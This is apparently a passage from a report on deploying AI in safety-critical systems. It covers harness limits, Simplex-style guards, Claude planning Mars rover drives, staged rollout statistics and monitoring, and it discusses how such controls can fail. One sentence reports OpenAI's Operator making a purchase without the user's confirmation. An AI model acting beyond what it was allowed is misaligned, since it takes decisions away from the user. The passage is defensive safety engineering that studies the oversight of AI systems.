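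One-way data flow from the plant to the AI protects the plant even if an attacker takes over the AI completely. The strictest version uses a data diode, a fibre-optic link with a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the AI's side, so no signal can travel back. Staff must enter any of the AI's recommendations by hand. If a technician enters 50 of the AI's settings every shift without considering them, an attacker who controls the AI can still change the plant's settings.

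### AI in the layers of a plant network

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, published guidance on AI in operational technology. Seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain published it with them. The guidance uses the Purdue Model, which sorts a plant's computers into levels by their distance from the physical process.

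| Level | What it contains | Uses of AI the agencies describe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | A source of data for training models |
| 1 | Controllers for one machine or line | Small pre-trained models that spot local anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Control-room systems for one process | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Systems that supervise the whole site | Predicting maintenance; recommendations to operators |
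| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows or analyse exported data |

The models at the lower levels are mostly predictive models trained for a single job. The agencies place language models at the top, where the models would typically work on data that has already left the control network. They write that operators "almost certainly should not" use language models to make decisions about physical safety. AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. A language model can invent a plausible but false reading, and an operator could believe it and run the plant in an unsafe state.

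The advice is sound but hard to apply in practice, because work that looks like an office task can include safety decisions. For example, a language model on the business network, at level 4, might plan next month's maintenance and postpone the test of a pressure-relief valve.

The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI has no standing connection back in, because such a connection would give attackers a permanent route into the plant. Where data must cross to the business network, they recommend one-way transfers through a staging area that staff can audit. An attacker who steals the exported data could still use it to plan a more precise attack, so the agencies ask operators to prioritize protecting engineering records, such as wiring diagrams and safety logic, which stay useful to an attacker for years.

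Under the guidance, operators should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI fails, and should set performance and safety thresholds below which they do so. Their emergency procedures should cover the new ways the AI can fail and how to bypass or replace it. The agencies suggest no figures for the thresholds, and the guidance is voluntary. Returning to manual control also requires staff who can still run the plant by hand, and the agencies warn that reliance on AI may erode those skills.

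The agencies illustrate the advice with a system that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. The system has read-only access to plant data, and a simple statistical check flags any prediction far outside the usual range. The check would miss a wrong prediction that looked plausible. In a related fictional case, a company wants AI to give 30 days' warning of generator failures, and the only risk the agencies list is that staff replace parts too early. A missed failure would be worse, especially if the company had cut routine inspections because it trusted the predictions.

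### What the agent can change

The agencies urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before staff notice it. Limits on the size and rate of changes slow that escalation. For example, an agent might adjust the pressure in a water main that normally runs at 5 bar, within a harness that rejects any change larger than 0.1 bar and allows one change an hour. If the agent misplaces a decimal point and requests 50 bar, the harness rejects the request and the pressure does not change.

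The rate limit would still allow a steady drift. Over an unattended weekend of 62 hours, the agent could add 6.2 bar in permitted steps and reach 11.2 bar, above the 10 bar at which the relief valve opens. The company therefore also needs to restrict the agent to a fixed range, say 4 to 6 bar. It should apply the rate limit only to the agent, because the emergency equipment may have to cut the pressure at once when a pipe bursts.

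A rule-based check compares each proposed action with fixed rules and the current state of the plant before the action takes effect. It can block dangerous combinations that a size limit misses, such as taking one cooling pump out of service while the other is off. Engineers can test the check thoroughly because it is a small program with few inputs.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call this kind of checking runtime verification. Engineers who cannot show in advance that a system will behave safely in all circumstances can instead check that it behaves safely in the circumstances it meets. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend checking lesser rules whose violation is a warning rather than an accident. For example, a self-driving car might have to stay at least one metre from pedestrians, and frequent breaches would suggest a dirty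 sensor or a design fault. The water company could get similar warnings by counting how often its harness rejects the agent's requests.

Rules cover only the dangers that somebody thought to write down, and they usually judge one action at a time. In simulation, the operator can test a whole plan on a computer model of the equipment before carrying it out, and can find that twenty permitted steps would together empty a reservoir. This takes time, so it suits the next day's schedule better than a decision the plant needs within a second. A plan can also pass in simulation and fail in the plant if the simulation is inaccurate, for example because it omits a leak in the real reservoir.

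### A trusted controller in reserve

If an operator wants an AI system to control equipment continuously, engineers can add a simple controller that takes over when the equipment is about to leave its safe range. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known version of this design, Simplex, in the 1990s. The broader practice is called runtime assurance, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269-17, endorses it.

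A Simplex system has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a switch that monitors the equipment. The complex controller runs the equipment most of the time. The switch has to transfer control to the simple controller while the simple controller can still keep the equipment safe.

Suppose an AI system controls the flow of petrol into a storage tank that overflows at 1,000 centimetres. The simple controller can do only one thing, which is to close the inlet valve. The switch must hand over control when the gauge reaches

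switching level = 1,000 − *v* × (*c* + *s*) − *e*

Here *v* is the fastest the level can rise, *c* is the time between checks, *s* is the time the valve takes to close, and *e* is the furthest the gauge can read below the true level. If the level can rise 2 centimetres a minute, the switch checks every minute, the valve takes 4 minutes to close, and the gauge can read 5 centimetres too low, the switching level is 985 centimetres. In the worst case, the petrol stops exactly at the brim, so a careful engineer would add a further margin.

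The formula uses no properties of the AI, so the switching level stays the same when the model changes. If the harness limits the rise to 1 centimetre a minute, the switching level can be as high as 990 centimetres, and the switch will interrupt the AI less often.

The design needs a safe state that the simple controller can reach. A tank can stop filling and a train can halt, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Even shutting down a reactor can be complicated, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out with reference to Fukushima, and may need expert operators as well as automatic equipment.

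### Two drives on Mars

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) combined several of these limits in December 2025, when it had Claude plan two drives for the Perseverance rover. Nobody can steer the rover live because a radio signal takes about 4 to 24 minutes to reach Mars (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*). Human drivers normally plan a trail of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and send it to the rover. They have good reason to be careful, since an earlier rover, Spirit, sank into soft soil in 2009 and never moved again.

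According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude used high-resolution orbital photographs and terrain-slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers also supplied material from their years of driving the rover. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a route, then reviewed and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which JPL's drivers also use. A fixed command language restricts what the model can instruct the rover to do, since software can reject anything that is not a valid command.

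The engineers ran the commands through a digital twin, a software replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. NASA JPL describes this as a test of whether the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic says the test also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

The drivers then made some small changes. Part of the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Ground photographs showed the ripples more clearly than orbital ones, and the drivers divided the route there more precisely than Claude had. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The second drive took two and a half hours. Anthropic reports that the engineers estimate using Claude this way would halve route-planning time.

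The two organisations disagree about how much people contributed. NASA JPL says the AI created the route without input from human route planners, using the same imagery and data they use. Anthropic says the drivers altered the plan after looking at ground images Claude had not seen. Anthropic's account is more specific and less flattering to its own product, so it is probably more accurate.

The rover steers between waypoints with a system called AutoNav, and Claude never controlled the wheels. Steven Lee, the rover's project manager, explained in The Straits Times' *NASA's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars* that the rover photographs the ground ahead in stereo, builds a three-dimensional map and selects the safest path to its goal. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, an animation of the second drive, shows the alternative paths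 that the rover's software compared along the way.

These descriptions suggest which layer would have caught which mistake:

| Mistake in Claude's plan | Layer most likely to catch it |
|---|---|
| A command the rover's software cannot run | Simulation |
| A slope too steep for the rover | Simulation or AutoNav |
| A boulder too small to show up from orbit | AutoNav |
| A dead end among rocks | Drivers' review; AutoNav might prevent a collision but not the wasted drive |
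| Soft sand that looks smooth and level | Drivers' review, if the ground images reveal it |

Soft sand is the most worrying case in the table because it resembles how Spirit got stuck. Chiu, Wilson and colleagues, some of them JPL engineers, explain in *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) that the rover's onboard planner judges ground by its shape. Ground with a safe shape can still make the wheels slip badly. The rover estimates slip by comparing how far its wheels have turned with how far its cameras show it has moved. If the wheels turn through 10 metres and the rover advances 4, the slip is 0.6. The rover can measure this only after its wheels are already in the sand. A simulation would predict the problem only if someone had specified how soft the ground was.

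JPL depended heavily on its drivers to prevent the kind of accident that ended Spirit's travels, and the one change that Anthropic describes in detail concerned sand. The possible harm was also limited because there was nobody on Mars to hurt, so the worst outcome was the loss of the rover and the rest of its mission.

NASA does not appear to have announced any further drives planned by a general-purpose model. Verma, JPL's chief engineer for robotic operations, wrote in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (October 2026) that the team was still exploring the use of generative AI to guide AutoNav. Perseverance had driven 45.2 kilometres by then, and the two drives that Claude planned make up about 1% of that distance. Verma also reported that the team had raised the rover's tilt limit to 24 degrees after thousands of simulations. Operators who want to loosen a limit should expect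 to do similar work first.

General-purpose models perform much worse without such layers. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) had four models drive a real Toyota Corolla slowly around a course of cones in a car park by commanding its steering and speed. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt. No other attempt by any model got past the halfway point. The Mars rover stayed where it was until JPL had finished checking, but the car could keep moving while a model worked out its next command, so a slow answer could be as bad as a wrong one.

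### Depending on the AI or on its guards

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways to make a system containing AI safe, which they call the trustworthiness and dependability perspectives. In the first, engineers try to make the AI itself reliable enough through careful training, testing and internal safeguards. In the second, they rely on the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler components, called guards, that check its behaviour and step in when necessary. Most real systems lie between the two.

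They favour guards because testing alone cannot support a claim of very high reliability. For conventional equipment, engineers also rely on a detailed understanding of the design, but nobody understands a large neural network that well. A conventional guard is simple enough for engineers to understand, so they can make a strong claim about the whole system's reliability while assuming little about the AI.

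For a single demand on the system, the reasoning is

*P*(accident) = *P*(AI acts dangerously) × *P*(guard fails, given that it does)

If the AI acts dangerously once in 100 demands and the guard then fails once in 10,000, an accident happens once in a million demands. Making the AI act dangerously a tenth as often would reduce accidents as much as making the guard fail a tenth as often, but engineers have established ways to show that a guard has improved.

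Making the AI itself more reliable is still worthwhile, because the guard then has fewer dangerous actions to stop. Frequent interventions are also expensive. A power company won't keep an AI controller that trips the plant every week, even if the plant shuts down safely each time.

### When the guard needs a picture of the world

A guard can only check an action against the readings it receives, so it can work perfectly and still fail to prevent an accident. Suppose the gauge in the petrol tank sticks at 900 centimetres while the AI keeps filling the tank at 2 centimetres a minute. The guard, a switch that relies on that gauge, does not trip, and the tank overflows 50 minutes later.

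Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between a local model, which records the current situation, such as the petrol level or the position of a pedestrian, and a domain model, which describes how things behave, such as how quickly a car can brake. Engineers can usually write the domain model, but the local model is the difficult part.

For some jobs, conventional instruments can supply the information that a guard, a separate system that keeps the AI within safe limits, needs. If a drone is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace, an ordinary navigation system can tell where it is and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. But a self-driving car has to recognise people, vehicles and road signs, and nobody knows how to do that well without machine learning. A guard that relies on the car's own AI to find pedestrians will miss the same pedestrians the AI misses.

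In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds its lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, classified her as "other", a vehicle, a bicycle, unknown, and a bicycle again. Because the classification kept changing, the software never correctly predicted her path. A sophisticated guard using the same classifications would have had the same problem, but a cruder one that checked only for a solid object in the way might have braked.

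A language model's judgements are hard to check in the same way as a vision system's outputs. A simple program can reject a prescription above the maximum dose, but it cannot tell whether the patient has the disease that the drug treats. If the hospital uses a second language model to check the diagnosis, it cannot verify that model either.

JPL's work on wheel slip suggests what an operator can do when a guard does need AI. Chiu and colleagues trained a neural network on 43,000 images from 45 kilometres of Perseverance's driving to predict slip from the look of the ground. For each patch of ground, the network estimates a middle value for the slip, and low and high values that should enclose most outcomes. The patch's score is either the middle value or the gap between the low and high values, whichever is larger, so a patch can score badly because the predicted slip is high or because the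 prediction is uncertain. If the middle value is 0.1 but the range runs from 0.05 to 0.65, the score is 0.6, as bad as if the network had predicted a slip of 0.6.

The network adds to the planner's existing checks on shape. Chiu and colleagues have tested it on a rover on Earth, where it could guide the planner. Its obvious weakness is that it has had few examples of the accident it is supposed to prevent, because Perseverance's drivers have been careful and the rover has seldom slipped badly. The network's estimate of its uncertainty comes from the same limited data.

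### Diversity, layers and small domains

Bloomfield and Rushby offer several ways around the difficulty. For example, an operator can sometimes change the job so that a simple guard is enough. A driverless shuttle bus needs advanced perception if it shares a street with pedestrians, but not if it runs on its own fenced track.

Where that is impossible, engineers can use diverse systems, built differently and trained on different data, in the hope that they will not make the same mistakes. If two systems each fail independently once in 10,000 demands, they fail together once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this argument simplistic. Some situations are hard for any system to interpret, and engineers have no feasible way to confirm the degree of independence this figure requires. If just 1 in 100 of one system's failures comes from a situation that also makes the other fail, the two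 will fail together about once in a million demands, a hundred times as often as independence would imply.

Claude and AutoNav were usefully diverse on the Mars drives because Claude planned from orbital photographs while AutoNav used the rover's own cameras. Two language models reading the same report are much less diverse, especially if one developer trained both.

Bloomfield and Rushby want diverse systems to form only the middle layers of a defence. They take the idea from nuclear power, where a control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range without stopping it, and a shutdown system stops it if a safety limit is broken. The strong safety claim rests on the shutdown system, and the limitation system makes shutdowns rare.

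They imagine a similar arrangement for a car. The main AI might identify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A simple emergency system would detect an unknown obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A separate safety system, which also uses AI but doesn't try to identify objects, could change lanes before hard braking became necessary.

For cars, the last layer may not be adequate. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests of automatic emergency braking that found it somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all effective against side-on collisions at intersections. Braking systems also can't prevent harms other than collisions, such as the dozens of cases San Francisco has reported in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency crews. A more sensitive emergency system might catch more dangers, but it would also brake for harmless ones, and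 the main AI would have to avoid good manoeuvres that might set it off.

Restricting the AI to certain conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain, makes every layer's task easier. Driving on a motorway is simpler than driving through a city, so a company could make its safety argument for motorways only and have the system disengage anywhere else. But something has to recognise when the car has left the permitted conditions, which is a smaller version of the perception problem, and engineers have to show that it does so accurately enough.

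It is easier to confirm that an AI system is operating within its permitted conditions in a power station than in a car. A utility could allow the system to adjust a turbine only at steady full power with every sensor working, and conventional instruments can confirm both conditions. A hospital that wanted to restrict a model to routine cases has no such instrument, because deciding whether a case is routine is often part of the diagnosis.

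## Staged rollout and the evidence it gives

Technical limits cap the harm a bad output can do, but they do not show how often the model produces one. Operators can learn this through staged rollout, in which they expand the model's use or authority in steps and take each step only if the evidence from the previous one supports it. Drug companies expand clinical trials in a similar way.

### Seven stages

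Suppose the factory had introduced its repair adviser in stages. It would have begun with offline tests, in which the model answered questions from old repair records and engineers marked the answers. The engineers could also have made small random changes to each question and counted how often the answer stayed the same. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) calls this measure probabilistic robustness.

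Zhao warns that tests of a model alone can mislead because they leave out the fail-safes and human oversight around it. Such tests can also miss what an agent does once it has real tools and money. Rabanser and colleagues cite OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation even though internal assessments had found it capable.

The factory can simulate emergencies that rarely appear in its records, such as two pumps failing on the same night, and see what would happen if it followed the AI's advice. These tests give no evidence about anything the simulator's builders left out.

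In shadow mode, the model receives live requests, with their misspelt part numbers and missing readings, but no mechanic sees its answers. The engineers then have to decide which answers were right. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how assessors can do this for self-driving cars by fixing a rule for the correct decision in advance and applying it to what happened next. If somebody's action changed what happened next, the assessors have to simulate what would have happened without it, using data logged before the action, and the result depends on the simulation. This might be easier in the factory, because if mechanics replace a bearing that the model would have kept, an engineer can examine the old one for cracks.

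The next stage is advice with full review, in which an engineer approves each answer before a mechanic acts on it. The factory can see how mechanics phrase their questions and whether they follow the advice. It can also plant errors and measure how many the reviewers catch. It still doesn't know how the system would perform without a reviewer, and the log records any error the reviewer misses as a success.

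In limited live use, mechanics at one site act on the model's advice for a few kinds of repair without waiting for approval, and an engineer checks all of it afterwards. The factory sees for the first time what happens when people follow the model without a prior check, but only for those repairs and those mechanics. Wider use adds sites and jobs, which reveals local differences and rarer failures, but by then a shared flaw can affect every site.

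Finally, the factory checks only a random sample of the advice. This saves labour, but evidence accumulates more slowly. If an engineer checks one in ten of the 2,000 pieces of advice a year and finds no failures, the factory still has evidence from only 200 cases. The factory also shouldn't widen use and cut review in the same month, because if failures rose, it would not know which change was responsible.

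Before each stage, the factory should write down which results would let it move on and which would send it back. The figures here are invented:

| Stage | Move on if | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | No answer to 3,000 questions from old records is dangerous | Any answer is dangerous; after a fix, use new questions |
| Simulation | Trainees who follow the advice handle 100 staged faults safely | The advice makes a staged fault worse |
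| Shadow mode | No advice is dangerous in 1,000 live requests | Mechanics ask for kinds of help the tests left out |
| Advice with full review | Reviewers catch all of 150 planted errors | A reviewer approves dangerous advice |
| Limited live use | One site completes 300 repairs without dangerous advice | Anyone has an injury or near miss |
| Wider use | Each new site completes 300 repairs without dangerous advice | One fault could affect several sites |
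| Less review | The random sample contains no dangerous advice for a year | The sample contains any, or the vendor changes the model |

### What a clean record supports

The earlier formula for how many clean trials an operator needs also works in reverse. After *n* independent uses without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate *r* is

*r* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

This is almost exactly 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. When *n* is small, 3/*n* is too high and can exceed 100%, so the operator should use the full formula.

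| Uses without a failure | Upper limit, full formula | Upper limit, 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 150% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Three thousand uses without a failure therefore support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The two drives that Claude planned on Mars rule out only failure rates above about 78%. If planted errors are as subtle as the model's own, reviewers who catch all 150 of them probably miss fewer than 1 in 50 errors, the rate the factory had guessed in its risk estimate.

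One failure in 3,000 uses still supports a claim about the failure rate, but a weaker one, because the upper limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. If the factory ignores the failure and starts counting again, it gets another chance to pass by luck. When the true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, a single run of 3,000 uses has a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, but with ten separate runs there is a 40% chance that at least one does. This is a good reason to fix the number of cases, and what counts as a failure, before the stage begins.

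For rare accidents, collecting enough evidence soon becomes impractical. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe. This would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Real cars would eventually kill someone, and assessors would then have to estimate the death rate. If the rate were similar to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. The estimate would take even longer for safer cars because there would be fewer accidents to count.

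Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, made the general point decades earlier. Suppose that an assessor knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing. On their analysis, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has a 50% chance of getting through the next 1,000 and a 10% chance of getting through the next 9,000. To have a 50% chance of a billion more clean hours, the scale of the aviation target, it would first need to run cleanly for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Strong confidence in a very reliable system must therefore come mostly from what engineers knew before the test, such as that its design is simple and well understood.

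Fixing each fault as it appears does not solve the problem. The worst faults tend to show up first, so later fixes improve the program less. Littlewood and Strigini report tests of a command and control system in which total test time rose almost twelvefold while the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and they think the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again.

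### Letting each safe period justify the next

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, estimate the chance that a system will get through a limited period, such as the next few months, without a mishap. The operator starts with some prior confidence and very little exposure, and each safe period justifies more exposure in the next.

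Let *P* be the operator's confidence, before any use, that the system has no dangerous fault. This confidence might come from the design and from offline tests. Let *k* be the amount of future use divided by the amount of past use. If there is a fault after all, let *y* be the chance that it would have stayed hidden through all the past use. Given a clean record so far, the chance of no mishap in the future use is

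*R* = [*P* + (1 − *P*) × *y*<sup>*k*+1</sup>] / [*P* + (1 − *P*) × *y*]

The numerator is the chance that past and future use are both clean, and the denominator is the chance that past use is clean. Because *y* is unknown, the method uses the value that makes *R* lowest. A severe fault would probably have caused a mishap already, and a very mild one probably won't cause one soon, so the worst case lies in between. If *P* is 92% and *k* is 5, the worst value of *y* is about 0.7 and *R* is about 95%. After one clean month, an operator who began 92% confident can therefore be about 95% confident that the next five months will be clean at the same level of use.

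Bishop and colleagues apply this to a small fleet of self-driving test cars. The developer is 80% confident that the cars will have no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, which is close enough to having no fault for a short trial. It wants at least a 90% chance of no mishap in each new period, which makes *k* equal to 3. After one car drives for a month without a mishap, three cars can drive for the second month and nine for the third. Having completed 13 car-months, the fleet can then drive 39 more, which would take nine cars about 4.3 months.

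The method gives no such assurance about the first month, because there is no clean record yet. The developer has only its initial 80% to rely on, so it has to limit the possible harm another way, such as by keeping a trained driver in the car.

A growing fleet uses up the allowance faster. When *k* is 5, a clean year justifies five more years for a fleet of constant size, but only about a year and a half for one that keeps adding cars at a steady rate. An operator that starts with little confidence also has to grow slowly. With a prior of 50%, it can be 95% sure about a further period only one-fifth as long as the past one.

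The calculation assumes that the system and its use stay the same, that past demands were representative of future ones, that mishaps on different demands are independent, and that no mishaps have occurred. A single mishap would show that the system has a dangerous fault, and the operator would need a different method to rebuild confidence.

### How general-purpose AI strains the assumptions

Nobody could honestly be 92% confident that a language model will never make a dangerous mistake. Bishop and colleagues find such confidence plausible only for very simple systems, such as a monitor that stops a mine vehicle when an obstacle is ahead. An operator of general-purpose AI could therefore base its prior confidence on a simple guard, and count a dangerous action as a mishap only if it gets past the harness. But a clean record would still depend partly on the AI, because the AI determines which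 situations the guard has to handle. A guard that has blocked every dangerous request from one model may not detect those from another model.

The mix of demands usually changes as use widens. Suppose the factory's 3,000 clean uses include 2,900 from the day shift and 100 from the night shift. The overall upper limit is 1 in 1,000, but the limit for the night shift alone is about 1 in 33. If the factory then introduces the adviser at a plant that does most of its repairs at night, the night-shift limit is the relevant one. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing AI components in autonomous systems, keeps a separate estimate of the failure rate for each operating situation. The factory could do the same for shifts, sites and types of equipment, but it would have much less evidence for each.

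Language models' failures are often not independent. In Li and colleagues' tests, all of Claude Opus 5's failures came from just over half the tasks. Running 150 questions 20 times each therefore gives less evidence than running 3,000 different questions once. If the model answers each question the same way every time, the upper limit on its failure rate is closer to 3/150, or 1 in 50. A cautious operator would count distinct cases, treating fifty requests about the same pump as little more than one case.

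Staff also leave some failures unrecorded. If a factory records only one dangerous answer in five, because mechanics notice the others and ignore them without reporting them, 3,000 uses without a recorded failure support a limit of 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 1,000. The log also has to record the kind of each failure. Salako and Muhammad give an example in which a car's safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, two by intervening needlessly and two by missing a danger. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not distinguish the two kinds. They show that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to be cautious.

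A small trial may never reveal the worst failure. If a model gives disastrous advice once in 100,000 uses, a pilot with 3,000 uses has only a 3% chance of seeing it. An industry that uses the model a million times a year will get such advice about ten times. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large conventional systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. The operator of a single site could ignore such a fault, but across 5,000 sites it would cause an error about once a year. An operator who moves from a pilot to a whole fleet in one step, as NIVA's makers did, therefore has to rely on caps for protection against the rarest failures.

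### When the vendor updates the model

All of this evidence applies to one version of the system, which includes the model, its instructions, its tools and the documents it can search. The operator can therefore invalidate the evidence even by rewriting a prompt.

After a change, assessors usually either keep all of the earlier evidence or discard it all. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose counting part of it. In their example, a self-driving car has driven in a city through autumn and winter without failing, and will now drive there in spring and summer. The assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 driving situations, and 90% confident that the summer failure rate is no higher than the winter one. On these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter situations count about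 as much as 120 failure-free summer ones. More winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), an earlier study of the same problem, old evidence could count in full only if the assessor were certain that the new conditions were no worse.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates for future work. An update can make some results worse, as GPT-6 Astra's did, so an operator would find 90% confidence hard to justify for a new language model. A vendor's good record helps less than it seems to. If an operator starts with no prior knowledge and a vendor's first five updates all prove safe, a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use for development methods gives a six-in-seven chance that the sixth is safe.

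Operators have three main ways to deal with updates. The simplest is to arrange with the vendor to keep using one dated version of the model until the operator chooses to change. Without such an arrangement, the model may change without the operator knowing.

The second is regression testing. The operator keeps a file of cases that the old version handled correctly, including every past near miss, and runs the new version on all of them. This finds abilities that the new version has lost, but it gives much less evidence about new kinds of failure. It also becomes less informative if engineers keep adjusting the instructions until the new version passes, because they are then fitting the system to the test.

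The third is a return to shadow mode, with the new version running beside the old one on live requests. If their outputs match on 98% of 1,000 requests, the engineers can concentrate on the 20 that differ. They should still check a sample of the others, because two models from the same vendor may share a mistake. The factory would need six months to collect 1,000 requests. With a deadline like the Department of War's 30 days, it would have about 164. Even if none of them failed, the engineers could only support an upper limit of about 1.8% on the failure rate.

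Staying on an older model also has disadvantages. An operator who kept GPT-5.2 so that existing evidence would still apply, for example, would have missed the much greater consistency that Li and colleagues found in GPT-6 Astra. The older model may also remain open to attacks that the vendor has fixed in the new one, and the vendor may withdraw it before the operator has finished testing its replacement. Conventional engineering has the same difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that some spacecraft carried old, slow computers partly because certification took so long, and that faster ones might have allowed better programming methods.

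An operator can reduce these drawbacks by relying less on the model's track record and more on limits that stay in place when the model is updated, such as a relief valve or a short list of approved repairs.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Doctronic's pilot in Utah has published stages. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the AI system renews clinicians' existing prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. It can renew a drug for up to 90 days. The pilot excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections, and the system refers uncertain cases to a physician.

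Healthesystems reports that the pilot runs for 12 months in three phases. In the first, a physician reviews the renewals for 250 patients before they go to a pharmacy, and Doctronic sends the state a monthly report of requests, acceptances, refusals and the physician's decisions. In the second, the review comes afterwards, and licensed reviewers check every decision for the next 1,000 patients. In the third, the AI works with less review. This is close to the order described above, with full review first and then limited live use.

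Accounts differ on whether the first threshold is 250 patients in all or 250 reviews for each class of drug. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Medical Economics (2026) both describe 250 reviews per class. If 250 patients cover all 192 drugs, the average is 1.3 patients per drug, and a clean result would give almost no evidence about most of them. With 250 clean reviews in each class, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1.2% for every class.

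Before the launch, Doctronic told the state that its system had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases. That is four mismatches, which puts the 95% upper limit on the mismatch rate at about 1.8%. But according to Becker's Hospital Review, these were urgent care cases, and the company itself reviewed them. Choosing a treatment for a new sore throat is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on an antidepressant, so the test cases did not represent the work the system would do in Utah.

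The live results were less impressive. In the first five months, according to TechTarget, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, but the state's AI office has begun an independent review.

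At these rates, 250 cases would include about 180 recommended renewals, and physicians would disagree with about 16 of them. Some disagreements may be harmless, such as a preference for a 30-day supply over a 90-day one. Others could mean that a patient would have kept taking a drug that had become dangerous. The percentage alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds, which is the weakness Salako and Muhammad found in coarse logs.

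In the published summaries, each phase ends after a set number of patients. The summaries give no rate of disagreement that would delay the next phase or reverse the last one. A patient count ensures that physicians review a certain amount of evidence, but a system could reach it with any number of errors. The state could also require, for example, that physicians find no more than one dangerous renewal among the first 250 in a class. Meeting that requirement would support an upper limit of about 1.9% on the rate of dangerous renewals, and a class that failed would stay under full review.

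*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the state's scheme also included pilots from Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined. Each company needs its own evidence, because the results from Doctronic's first 250 patients reveal little about how often another company's system will make a dangerous mistake, even if both companies buy their underlying model from the same developer.

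## Monitoring, human approval and withdrawal

A staged rollout tests an AI system under the conditions of the trial, and those conditions change once people use it every day. The factory buys new machines, mechanics find shorter ways to phrase their questions, and the engineer who reviews the repair adviser's answers gets used to finding nothing wrong. The operator then has three safeguards, all of which act after the model has produced an output: monitoring outputs and their results, having a person approve outputs before they take effect, and withdrawing the system when it goes wrong.

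### What to record

If the factory's risk estimate is right, its adviser will kill someone about once in 1,250 years. A log of deaths would stay empty for decades even if the adviser were getting steadily worse, so the factory has to count events that happen more often.

| Record | Example | What a rise could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | The reviewer finds a wrong torque setting | The model, its instructions or its documents have got worse |
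| Near misses | A mechanic isolates the wrong pump on the adviser's word and notices before opening it | Errors are getting past the reviewer |
| Overrides | The reviewer changes or rejects an answer | The answers are worse, or the reviewer is stricter |
| Blocked actions | The harness rejects a request outside the permitted range | The agent is in situations its designers did not plan for |
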